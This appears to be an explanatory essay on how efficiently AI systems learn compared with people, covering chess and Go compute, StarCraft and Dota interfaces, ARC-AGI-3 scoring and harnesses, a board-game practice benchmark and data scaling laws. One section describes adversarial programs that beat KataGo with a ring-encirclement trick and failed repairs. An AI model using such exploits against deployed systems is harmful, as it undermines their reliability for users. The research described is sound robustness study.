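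Programs can learn something from the number of games a human could play. FUSc#, a chess program from 2008, improved considerably after 119 games, but its developers estimated that it would need more than 50,000. Its rating peaked at about 2000, which is the level of a strong club player and far below a champion's.

The lack of success since 2016 is only weak evidence that the task is beyond current methods. In the survey, a task is feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year, and few laboratories have a reason to try when self-play is so easy to run. The wording also limits the number of games but not the amount of computing, so a program could search for a week before every move of its 50,000 games and still qualify. EfficientZero similarly gets 90 hours of simulation out of two hours of Atari.

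### Calculation and energy during play

Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, and IBM put Kasparov's rate at about three. Nobody has played the match with both sides searching at the same rate. An old rule of thumb in computer chess is that doubling a program's speed adds 50 to 70 points to its Elo rating, a scale on which a player 200 points ahead can expect to score about three-quarters of the points. Going from 200 million positions to three means halving the speed 26 times, which would lower the rating by 1,300 to 1,800 points. A machine that began at Kasparov's level would then play like a beginner or a casual player. The rule was never meant for so large a change in speed, but the slower machine would almost certainly be weaker.

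Positions per second is a poor measure of computing power when programs do different amounts of computation per position. In its match with Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, but AlphaZero used far more arithmetic per position because it evaluated each one with a large neural network.

Energy is easier to compare, at least roughly. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. At 225 watts each, the graphics processors alone would have drawn about 40 kilowatts, or 2,000 times the 20 watts a human brain uses. The version that played Lee used 48 TPUs, and AlphaGo Zero used only four, in a single machine that probably drew about a kilowatt. AlphaGo Zero was about 2,000 Elo points stronger than the version that beat Fan.

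Go programs have since become so strong that matching computing power no longer helps human players much. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) estimates that KataGo becomes superhuman at 64 visits per move. A visit is one step of search, and an ordinary laptop can run 64 in a reasonable thinking time.

If the 5,000 chips that played AlphaZero's training games each drew their rated maximum of 75 watts, nine hours of chess training would have used about 3,400 kilowatt-hours. A human brain uses about 4,700 kilowatt-hours in 27 years. The machine figure omits the surrounding computers, the cooling and every earlier experiment, while the human figure includes sleep and everything else besides chess. The totals are close enough that which one is smaller depends on what is counted.

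The strictest limit on computing is to forbid search, so that the network plays its first choice. DeepMind reported that this lowered AlphaGo Zero's rating from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo version that beat the European professional Fan Hui (3,144) and well below the one that beat Lee Sedol (3,739).

Chess networks have done better. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one that rates each legal move once, without exploring the moves that could follow, and picks the best. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. But it had learned from about 15 billion move ratings produced by Stockfish, which took the equivalent of 24 years of calculation on one processor. Because that search took place before the game, a ban on search during play limits inference compute but not training compute. Blitz also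 suits the network, because people have only a few minutes for the whole game and can't search much either.

### What the player sees and how fast it acts

In board games, AI and human players differ mainly in practice and computing power, while in video games they also differ in the interface they use. StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and control dozens of units at once while seeing only part of the map. In Dota 2, two teams of five, each player controlling one hero, try to destroy the other's base.

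The StarCraft and Dota programs also had far more practice than human players. DeepMind trained many versions of its StarCraft program, AlphaStar, against one another, and reported that each had up to 200 years of play. A professional who played ten hours a day for twenty years would have just over eight. OpenAI reported that its Dota team, OpenAI Five, played 45,000 years of games against itself in ten months, which is more than 5,000 such careers. A fair interface doesn't change this difference in practice, so a match played with one could show that the machine plays better than humans, but not that it learns better.

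AlphaStar won all ten of its private games against the professionals TLO and MaNa. It could observe the whole map at once, apart from areas hidden from both players, while a person has to move a camera to see more than one screen. DeepMind then built a version that also had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live match in January 2019. That single game is weak evidence that seeing the whole map had decided the earlier games, as many viewers concluded, because the new version had trained for only about a week and MaNa had already played five games against its predecessors. In DeepMind's internal tests, the camera version was almost as strong as the one without a camera. A later AlphaStar, which also used a camera, reached Grandmaster level in 2019 and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the public server, though few of those players were professionals.

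The number of actions was harder to make fair. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute in the first matches, fewer than MaNa's 390. But many human clicks are repetitions, while the program could make every action useful and speed up at important moments. According to Canaan and colleagues, the main complaint was that it controlled many units at once too efficiently. DeepMind later capped it at 22 actions in any five seconds. Haomiao Huang, a technology writer, argued that a program meant to help with real problems should exploit such advantages. That argument is reasonable if the aim is to develop useful methods, but it is irrelevant to comparing strategic skill.

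OpenAI Five received data directly from the game, including the health and attack strength of every visible unit at every moment, while a person must click on units one at a time to see this. It could also specify an ability, a target and a short delay in a single step, without moving a mouse. Motherboard called this "basically cheating" and pointed out that tournaments had disqualified people for using programmable mice. OpenAI gave the program a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, close to a person's. Even so, the AI researcher Mike Cook noticed that it interrupted spells and coordinated attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people. The delay doesn't make the program's reactions equal to a person's, because a person also has to notice the right event among many others and then move a hand.

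OpenAI never published a match in which its program had to read the screen and use a mouse, so nobody knows how much strength the interface added. Direct access to game data wasn't enough to beat professionals in 2018, when OpenAI Five had it and still lost at The International, the year's biggest Dota event. In April 2019 a version with more training beat OG, the world champions. That match still allowed only a limited selection of heroes, which removed much of the variety the program would have had to handle, but also removed choices that OG had practised.

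### People who practise against the machine

OG's players had little chance to study OpenAI Five before their match. Afterward, OpenAI let the public play against it for four days. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of the competitive games, but one team beat it ten times in a row. If humans had the same 0.6% chance of winning every game, the probability of ten straight wins would have been less than one in a billion billion. The team must have been far better than the other challengers or have found a weakness it could exploit repeatedly. Cook had warned in 2018 that the program might respond poorly to unusual tactics absent from self-play.

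Go provides a much clearer case. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary trained only to beat KataGo, by playing repeatedly against a frozen copy of it. Human amateurs can beat the adversary, but a later version won 97% of its games against KataGo searching 4,096 visits per move. The adversary lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo's network misjudges the danger, and KataGo doesn't try to save the ring until it is too late. More search didn't reliably help, as the adversary could win even when KataGo used 10 million visits per move.

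One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat several top Go programs without help from a computer. Any player can see the danger once someone has pointed it out, and Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach novices to defend against it.

They examined three ways of repairing the weakness:

| Repair | What the developers did | Result against new adversaries |
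|---|---|---|
| Practice positions | KataGo's team started a small share of its self-play games from positions typical of the attack | Adversaries won 91% of games against the December 2023 network (512 visits) and 56% against the May 2024 network (65,536 visits) |
| Repeated attack and defence | Researchers trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds | An adversary won 81% (512 visits) |
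| A different network | Researchers trained a new Go program on a vision transformer, which handles distant parts of the board differently | An adversary won 78% |

The figure for the different network comes from Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024). The first repair stopped the original adversary completely. The 91% came from an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, but most of the other successful attacks were new versions of the ring. People find these versions about equally easy to handle, whereas KataGo had to learn each one separately.

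The adversary that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the compute that had gone into its opponent. Extra search made the repaired versions harder to beat, so some of their protection comes from inference compute, but none of the three repairs eliminated the vulnerability.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays its equal may never see a position that both sides misjudge, so nothing corrects the mistake. If so, KataGo got less varied practice from millions of games than a person gets from a few hundred opponents. The explanation is plausible, and the failure of the third repair rules out the main alternative, that the older type of network caused the mistakes. But nobody has yet tested it by training a top program against a sufficiently varied set of opponents.

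These defeats make "superhuman" ambiguous. Adam Gleave, who led the research on repairs, now calls such programs "typically superhuman". Wu says they are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

Professionals prepare for particular rivals, which is a reason to test a machine against people who have studied it. Kasparov complained that he couldn't prepare this way for Deep Blue. A human champion who kept losing to one known trick wouldn't remain champion for long. But a human could learn from the first defeat, while the researchers attacked a frozen copy of KataGo that couldn't change between games. The amateur also didn't find the trick alone. An adversarial program needed about 500 days on a single graphics processor to learn to beat one of the repaired versions, so the human winner was using a great deal of machine practice.

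*Learning to Play* reports that Go players now study AlphaGo's games for ideas, so today's professionals are a different human baseline from those of 2016.

KataGo's average results are far better than any human's, and a player looking for a strong training partner can rely on that measure. Results against prepared opponents matter more for a system that strangers can probe thousands of times, because once one of them finds a weakness, that person can teach it to the others.

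## ARC-AGI-3 and learning an unfamiliar game

KataGo plays Go better than any person, but it needed about 4 million games of practice. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill acquired this way is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a single task by building in enough knowledge or adding enough practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, given its prior knowledge and the amount of experience it gets.

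Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The best models now score above 95% on this test and on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), practice probably explains part of their success. A model can generate millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions and train on the correct ones. While solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number codes for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. It was therefore already familiar with this kind of puzzle, even if the individual puzzles were new to it.

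### Games without instructions

The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 short video games written for the test. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and on each turn presses a key, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reactions don't help. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The prompt for models mentions only that they are playing a game, that they should win and how to reply.

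Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and shows the player how the game responds, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". A player still needs some prior knowledge, for example that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both with less than half the code of two separate programs. They published 25 games and kept 110 private, 55 of them for testing commercial models.

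The score depends on action efficiency, which compares the number of moves the AI needs with the number people need. Reasoning and the use of tools don't count as actions. For each level:

level score = (human baseline's actions ÷ AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio of human to AI actions is meant to penalise systems that try moves blindly until something works. Later levels carry more weight. In a six-level game, the last level counts for 29% of the score and the first for 5%. An AI that finishes only the first five levels can score at most 71%.

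To save money, testers stop a model when it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. By then the model could score at most 4% on that level, and the foundation calls the effect on scores negligible. But a stopped model also can't attempt the later levels, so the rule could lower the score of a model that starts slowly by much more. People instead had a time limit for each game.

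The baseline was originally the second-best of about ten people who played each game. In April 2026 the foundation replaced it with the median player, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution, so a strict baseline partly rewarded luck. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would lower the score for an otherwise good game by less. It estimated the combined effect of the two changes at half a percentage point. The new baseline can have a much larger effect for a model close to human efficiency. If the second-best player needed 10 actions and the median player 14, the score of an AI that took 20 would rise from 25% to 49%.

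### The people who set the baseline

The human data come from 458 members of the public who played in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize did not select them for skill at puzzles. They received about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they finished, and had one attempt at each game. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, published a few days later, reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. A typical successful attempt took about 8 minutes, much less than the two hours of practice in the Atari comparisons.

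The foundation kept only games that at least two people had finished independently. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person can finish them all. In the published results for the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All 10 players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. The private games are harder, so their completion rate is probably lower.

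The median for each level covers only the players who completed it. On the last level of bp35, it comes from only two people. Players who got stuck would presumably have needed more actions, so leaving them out makes the baseline better than a typical player's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

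In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum critic momom2 called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its measure to produce a striking result. The criticism of the 100% figure is fair. But the average tester's 48% was also far above every model's score at the time, so humans would have led with either figure as the reference. It is also more impressive for an AI to beat a demanding baseline.

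### GPT-6 Astra and its two harnesses

At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When the record of the game grows too long, it replaces the record with a summary, a step called compaction.

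OpenAI had shown in July how much these features mattered. After each move, the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from its notes and past moves. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without such settings keeps comparisons between models fair. Since Astra's release, ARC Prize has reported scores both with and without such settings.

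ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness. It published the total cost of each run on the 55 semi-private games, the set reserved for commercial models. Dividing that total by 55 gives the average cost per game.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost per game | Provider Adapter | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $678 | 98.4% | $330 |
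| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | $694 | 98.0% | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | $905 | 96.7% | $426 |

Astra did better with good memory and no extra reasoning than with poor memory and maximum reasoning. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the scores on matching harnesses as 62.7% and 7.8%, so Astra's is still about eight times as high.

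The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter is closer to equal conditions for comparing a model with people, because no human tester had to forget their reasoning after every move. It may still favour the model, because testers had no scratch pad, while Astra kept notes in its own compact code, with exact coordinates, the lengths of moving parts and lists of planned moves.

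A harness can also contain help from its designers. In a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a specially built harness from Duke University and 97.1% with it. On the game bp35, it scored 0% either way. The people who built that harness had worked with some of the public games, so its results partly reflect their practice. Harnesses improved by models also don't reliably transfer to new games. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* describes 2,025 evaluations in which the average gain on games held back from development was 2.8 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. This objection doesn't apply to Astra's 99.9%, because retained reasoning and compaction are general features that contain no strategies for these games.

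In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is good evidence that it needs less experience of a new game than a typical successful human player. Frontier models that work out a game's rules generally play it about as efficiently as people do. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

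Other companies have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, all from November 2026. The list doesn't name the harness, but Astra's family is listed at 99.95%, so the newer scores probably also come from harnesses suited to each provider. Smaller models remain far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so skill at static puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at games that require exploration.

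At least for small games with fixed rules, these results contradict the claim by Togelius and colleagues that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it has not seen. There is also some evidence from commercial games. OpenAI cites a recording of GPT-5.6 Sol winning a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which was released after the model's training cutoff. Because the game is a sequel, the model could already have known much about how to play it. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence, because the ARC-AGI-3 games have simple, closed goals and the same move always has the same effect.

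### Money, thinking and earlier experience

People cost much less per game than Astra. ARC Prize calculates that a tester who received $115 for a session of about nine games cost $12.78 per game attempted. Astra's runs cost 25 to 70 times as much per game. The gap is smaller per finished game, because people often failed. At the 42% completion rate of the public games, one finished game costs about $30 in fees and $5 in bonus, compared with $342 for Astra's 99.9% run. Since the private games are harder, the real gap is probably a little under tenfold.

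ARC Prize also gives a much lower estimate of the human cost, 0.067 cents per game, which covers only the energy the brain uses. That is a poor match for the price of an AI run, which covers chips, buildings and staff as well as electricity. A fair comparison would use either energy alone or full prices for both humans and AI.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper treats action efficiency as a single measure of data, time, computing and risk. The measure works well for data and risk, since each action reveals something about the game and may also lose it. It doesn't cover computing, because a model can think between moves for as long as its budget allows. For example, a harness called PRO-LONG let Astra run its own code, and the model wrote a simulator for a maze game and searched for solutions there before acting. The score doesn't count that work, just as the Atari score doesn't count EfficientZero's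 simulated play. Human testers could also think ahead without using actions, but they had no computer to do it for them and had to stop after 30 minutes.

Long reasoning isn't the main explanation for Astra's results, though, since it still scored 96.7% using the adapter with reasoning effort set to none. The adapter runs became cheaper as the effort rose, perhaps because better moves led to shorter games. The 99.9% score was the best of six adapter runs, but the worst was only about three points lower, so it matters little which run is reported. It matters much more in the standard harness, where scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%.

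People and models have different earlier experience even when both are playing a game for the first time. As in the Atari games, people have a lifetime of experience with objects and games, while models have been trained on far more text than anyone could read. The designers' restrictions make much of this knowledge less useful, but they can't remove a model's practice at similar games.

Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after ARC-AGI-3 and its format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* discusses the possibility that Anthropic trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a puzzle with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning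 thought this pattern was consistent with training on puzzles of the same type.

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result could be an isolated lapse, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a much lower total. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though by less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested. Practice on similar games could therefore plausibly explain part of the rise in scores since March, but we can't tell from Witness what was in the training data. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately different from the public ones, so such practice would help less, but it could still help.

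### Improving at the same game

ARC-AGI-3 ends when a player has finished a game once, but many human skills depend on repeating a task and correcting mistakes. EBR-bench tests this kind of learning with *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game in which a player explores a wilderness and tries to complete up to 21 objectives. An experienced person takes 2 to 4 hours to play once through the section used in the test.

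In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), models played this section of the board game 10 or 30 times. They had the rulebook, a card database and a map. They knew that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count, so they could use the rest to experiment and take notes. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below an experienced human player's score of 20 objectives.

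The models' main mistake was tactical. They took too much damage, which in this game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds. The models also tried few of the possible starting decks, although the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Giving them an expert's strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor notes were not the whole problem, though a later, more detailed guide helped more.

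Epoch AI then tested people under similar conditions. Thirteen participants completed the study, using a text interface built on the same game engine. Each was offered ten playthroughs, and the better of the final two counted, as it now does for models. This matches practice directly, with up to 60 hours of play per person. The best participant completed all 21 objectives.

In September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, Epoch AI reports. The best human participant had used the same card, but Epoch AI banned it because it let players skip most of the planning that the test is supposed to measure. Without the card, frontier models now score higher on average than the median person and occasionally match the best human participant.

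A high score doesn't show that a model improved with practice. A player who completes 16 objectives the first time and 17 the tenth time is better throughout than one who goes from 4 to 14, but the weaker player has gained far more from practice. Epoch AI therefore compares a model's result after eight learning playthroughs with its result in a separate run without any. It can't make people forget the game, so it compares their last two playthroughs with their first two. This could exaggerate human learning if people were only experimenting at the start, although the recordings showed them making a serious effort.

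By October 2026, most frontier models were gaining 2 to 3 objectives from the extra practice, and Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 in one experimental setting. In July, when the auditing group Generality Labs examined the test, the gains were zero or negative. The auditors found that the models' notes contained unresolved contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes. They suggested forcing models to reorganise their notes, but Epoch AI declined because it regards good note-keeping as part of the ability being tested. A more helpful harness might therefore produce larger gains.

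More recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identified Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The July finding no longer holds for the best models, which now gain almost as much from practice as people do.

Learning a new game efficiently and improving with practice are different abilities. An ARC-AGI-3 game usually takes a person a few minutes, and repeating a move in the same position gives the same result, so one good observation can be enough to work out a rule. In the *Earthborne Rangers* test, the rules are available from the start, but a poor result may come from bad luck with the cards, and a useful lesson has to last through many hours of play. A model can be excellent at working out hidden rules and still be poor at deciding which of its habits to change.

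Epoch AI notes that the ability to improve with practice also makes a model harder to assess before release, because the model could learn a dangerous skill during use, after its developer has tested it.

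## How much text people and language models learn from

The best models now work out an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game in fewer moves than a typical successful human player, but they have trained on far more text than any person could read. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions.

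Language models process text in units called tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones, so "cat" is usually one token and "photosynthesis" may be several. English averages roughly four tokens for every three words. At Patel's rate, someone awake for 16 hours a day takes in about 210 million words, or 280 million tokens, in 18 years. The rounder figure of 200 million is close enough, because the totals for models are thousands of times larger.

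Other estimates for people are similar. BabyLM, a competition to train language models on little text, limits entrants to 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, cite research finding that by age five, after about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do.

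| Learner | Tokens | Multiple of Patel's adult |
|---|---|---|
| Child of 5 | about 67 million | 0.3 |
| Child of 13 | about 130 million | 0.7 |
| Adult | about 200 million | 1 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 1.4 trillion | 7,000 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | 15 trillion | 75,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta, 2025) | 40 trillion | 200,000 |
| A model trained on 100 trillion tokens | 100 trillion | 500,000 |

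A person would need about 9 million years to take in 100 trillion tokens at this rate.

These multiples don't measure differences in sample efficiency, because the learners don't reach the same level. A model that has read 40 trillion tokens knows more law, medicine and programming than any one person does, so some of the extra text went into extra knowledge. Patel therefore also compares single skills. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if the teenager's first 16 years count as training. For office skills, AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes. A model in training may attempt a textbook problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do it once or twice.

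### Evolution and the senses

People may need less text because evolution did much of their learning in advance. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold as much as a trained model. It has about 3 billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it can be stored at two bits per letter in about 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a full byte per letter.) Only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins, and a frontier model takes up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution found good settings and goals for learning, while the knowledge itself builds up in the brain's connections during life.

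The genome is too small to store an encyclopaedia's worth of knowledge, but it could easily hold a short list of useful assumptions. The game-playing system that Tsividis and colleagues built learned about as fast as people because it assumed that the world contains objects, contacts and goals. Evolution could therefore have saved people a great deal of experience without storing much information. Patel's second reply avoids this problem by granting that pretraining may only catch up with evolution. A pretrained model should then learn new skills with as little teaching as an educated person, who can pick up another programming language without the help of a hundred professors.

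Others object that words are a small part of what a child takes in. Patel estimates that all sensory experience up to adulthood is equivalent to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, and some estimates are much higher. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun calculated that a four-year-old's eyes had delivered about 1,150 terabytes, almost 60 times the 20 terabytes of text he assumed for a large model. He assumed that each fibre of the optic nerve carries 80 bits a second, but measurements in guinea pigs suggest about 10. At that rate, and allowing somewhat for the overlap between the two eyes, a 12-year-old has received about 300 terabytes, or four times the size of a 40-trillion-token text collection.

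The best answer to this objection is that people who are blind from birth are just as intelligent as sighted people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, estimates that vision makes up more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain. The quantity of sensory data therefore can't be what makes people learn efficiently. Blind people still hear, touch and move around, though, so a small amount of the right experience may matter a lot. Byrnes adds that anyone who counts what people see should also count the images and video that developers use to train models.

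Patel also argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This argument is less convincing, because signs are words too, and a deaf child in a signing family may see about as many signs as a hearing child hears spoken words.

### Larger models

Large models need less data than small ones to reach the same result, and the brain is very large. It has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Patel estimates that frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is about 20 times as large as these models.

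How much that helps can be estimated from the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text completely. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E as 1.69, A as 406.4, B as 410.7, a as 0.34 and b as 0.28.

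Extra parameters reduce only the second term, so the most they can do is remove it. The resulting saving in data follows in four steps:

1. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. At the best split of a fixed budget, adding 1% to N and taking 1% from D leaves the loss unchanged, which means that a × A/N<sup>a</sup> = b × B/D<sup>b</sup>.
2. The model penalty is therefore 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data penalty, and the two together are 1.82 times the data penalty.
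3. With unlimited parameters the model penalty disappears. The loss stays the same if the data penalty grows to 1.82 times its old value.
4. The data penalty shrinks with D<sup>0.28</sup>, so the amount of data can fall by a factor of 1.82<sup>1/0.28</sup>, which is about 8.5.

Patel rounds this to 10. A brain-sized model with 20 times the parameters, instead of infinitely many, would shrink the gap by a factor of about 4.5. Dividing a 500,000-fold gap by 8.5 still leaves a gap of nearly 60,000-fold.

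The exact constants make little difference. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Its corrected exponents of 0.348 and 0.366 give a factor of about 7, as does the fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which sets both exponents to 0.353.

The starting model matters more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train small models on far more text than the best split would give them, because small models are cheap to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of about 55 with the original constants and about 165 with the corrected ones. Even then, the model would need hundreds of times as much text as a person. A model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion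 tokens has 20 tokens per parameter, which is the same ratio as Chinchilla and close to the best split. The factor of 7 to 10 is therefore about right for the largest models.

All of this assumes the formula holds far outside the range in which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it. Their models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens, so even the smallest run used 25 times the text of a human lifetime. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the predicted model's compute gets further from that of the fitted models. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula also fits badly when a model has very little data for its size. They excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, some of which had far higher losses than other runs with similar compute. A brain-sized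 model with a lifetime's text would have 0.000002 tokens per parameter. If those five runs are any guide, making models larger would save even less data than the formula predicts, but nobody knows why those losses were so high.

Comparing models with people by their loss is also a problem, because people don't get their abilities by reaching a low loss. By 2022, language models were already better than people at predicting the next token, yet people understand text despite their worse predictions. According to the formula, an infinitely large model trained on 200 million tokens would have a loss of about 3.6, compared with 1.9 for Chinchilla. It would be as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 38 equally likely options instead of 7. This is good evidence that enlarging today's models won't let them learn from a human amount of text, but it can't measure how far they are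 from people.

### Is the comparison fair?

Some people argue that most of the gap would disappear in a fair comparison, because the usual examples compare an educated person with an untrained network. The teenager's 20 hours at the wheel follow years of seeing, moving and watching traffic, while the network starts with random numbers. Dubey and colleagues' altered video game supports this view, because people became much slower once they couldn't recognise the objects in it.

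A trained model can also learn quickly. A frontier model can often use an invented notation correctly after one example, or unfamiliar software after reading its documentation once. This is called in-context learning, because the model learns from the text in its prompt and its parameters don't change. The ARC-AGI-3 results are the best evidence for it, and they weaken Patel's claim that pretrained models need huge amounts of data for anything new. However, the model loses an ability learned this way when the conversation ends, unless it keeps notes.

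Developers have also had little reason to save data while new text was plentiful. Training on the same text up to four times lowers the loss almost as much as using four times as much new text, but by about 40 passes, repeating it no longer helps. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining has a model study pairs of related documents and then write new ones to train on. This gave up to 60% of the improvement that researchers got from 20 times as much original text. Dreamer 4, an agent that practises inside a learned model of *Minecraft*, found diamonds after learning only from 2,500 hours of recordings, about a hundredth of the data that earlier systems used. EfficientZero V2 reduced the data needed for Atari games by a similar amount. Most of these methods use extra computing to save data, so a machine that learned from as little data as people do might compare worse with them on computing power.

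Byrnes accepts that comparing 30 hours of driving lessons with Waymo's full training data is unfair, but he says a fair comparison still leaves a gap. He argues that if a general learning program could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours, someone would have built it, since that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. The usual reply is that such a program might work but wouldn't fit in a car. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at most, or some 3,000 times fewer than the brain has synapses. That limit could explain why a car needs so much data, but not why nobody has demonstrated the program in a data centre, which has room for a much larger model.

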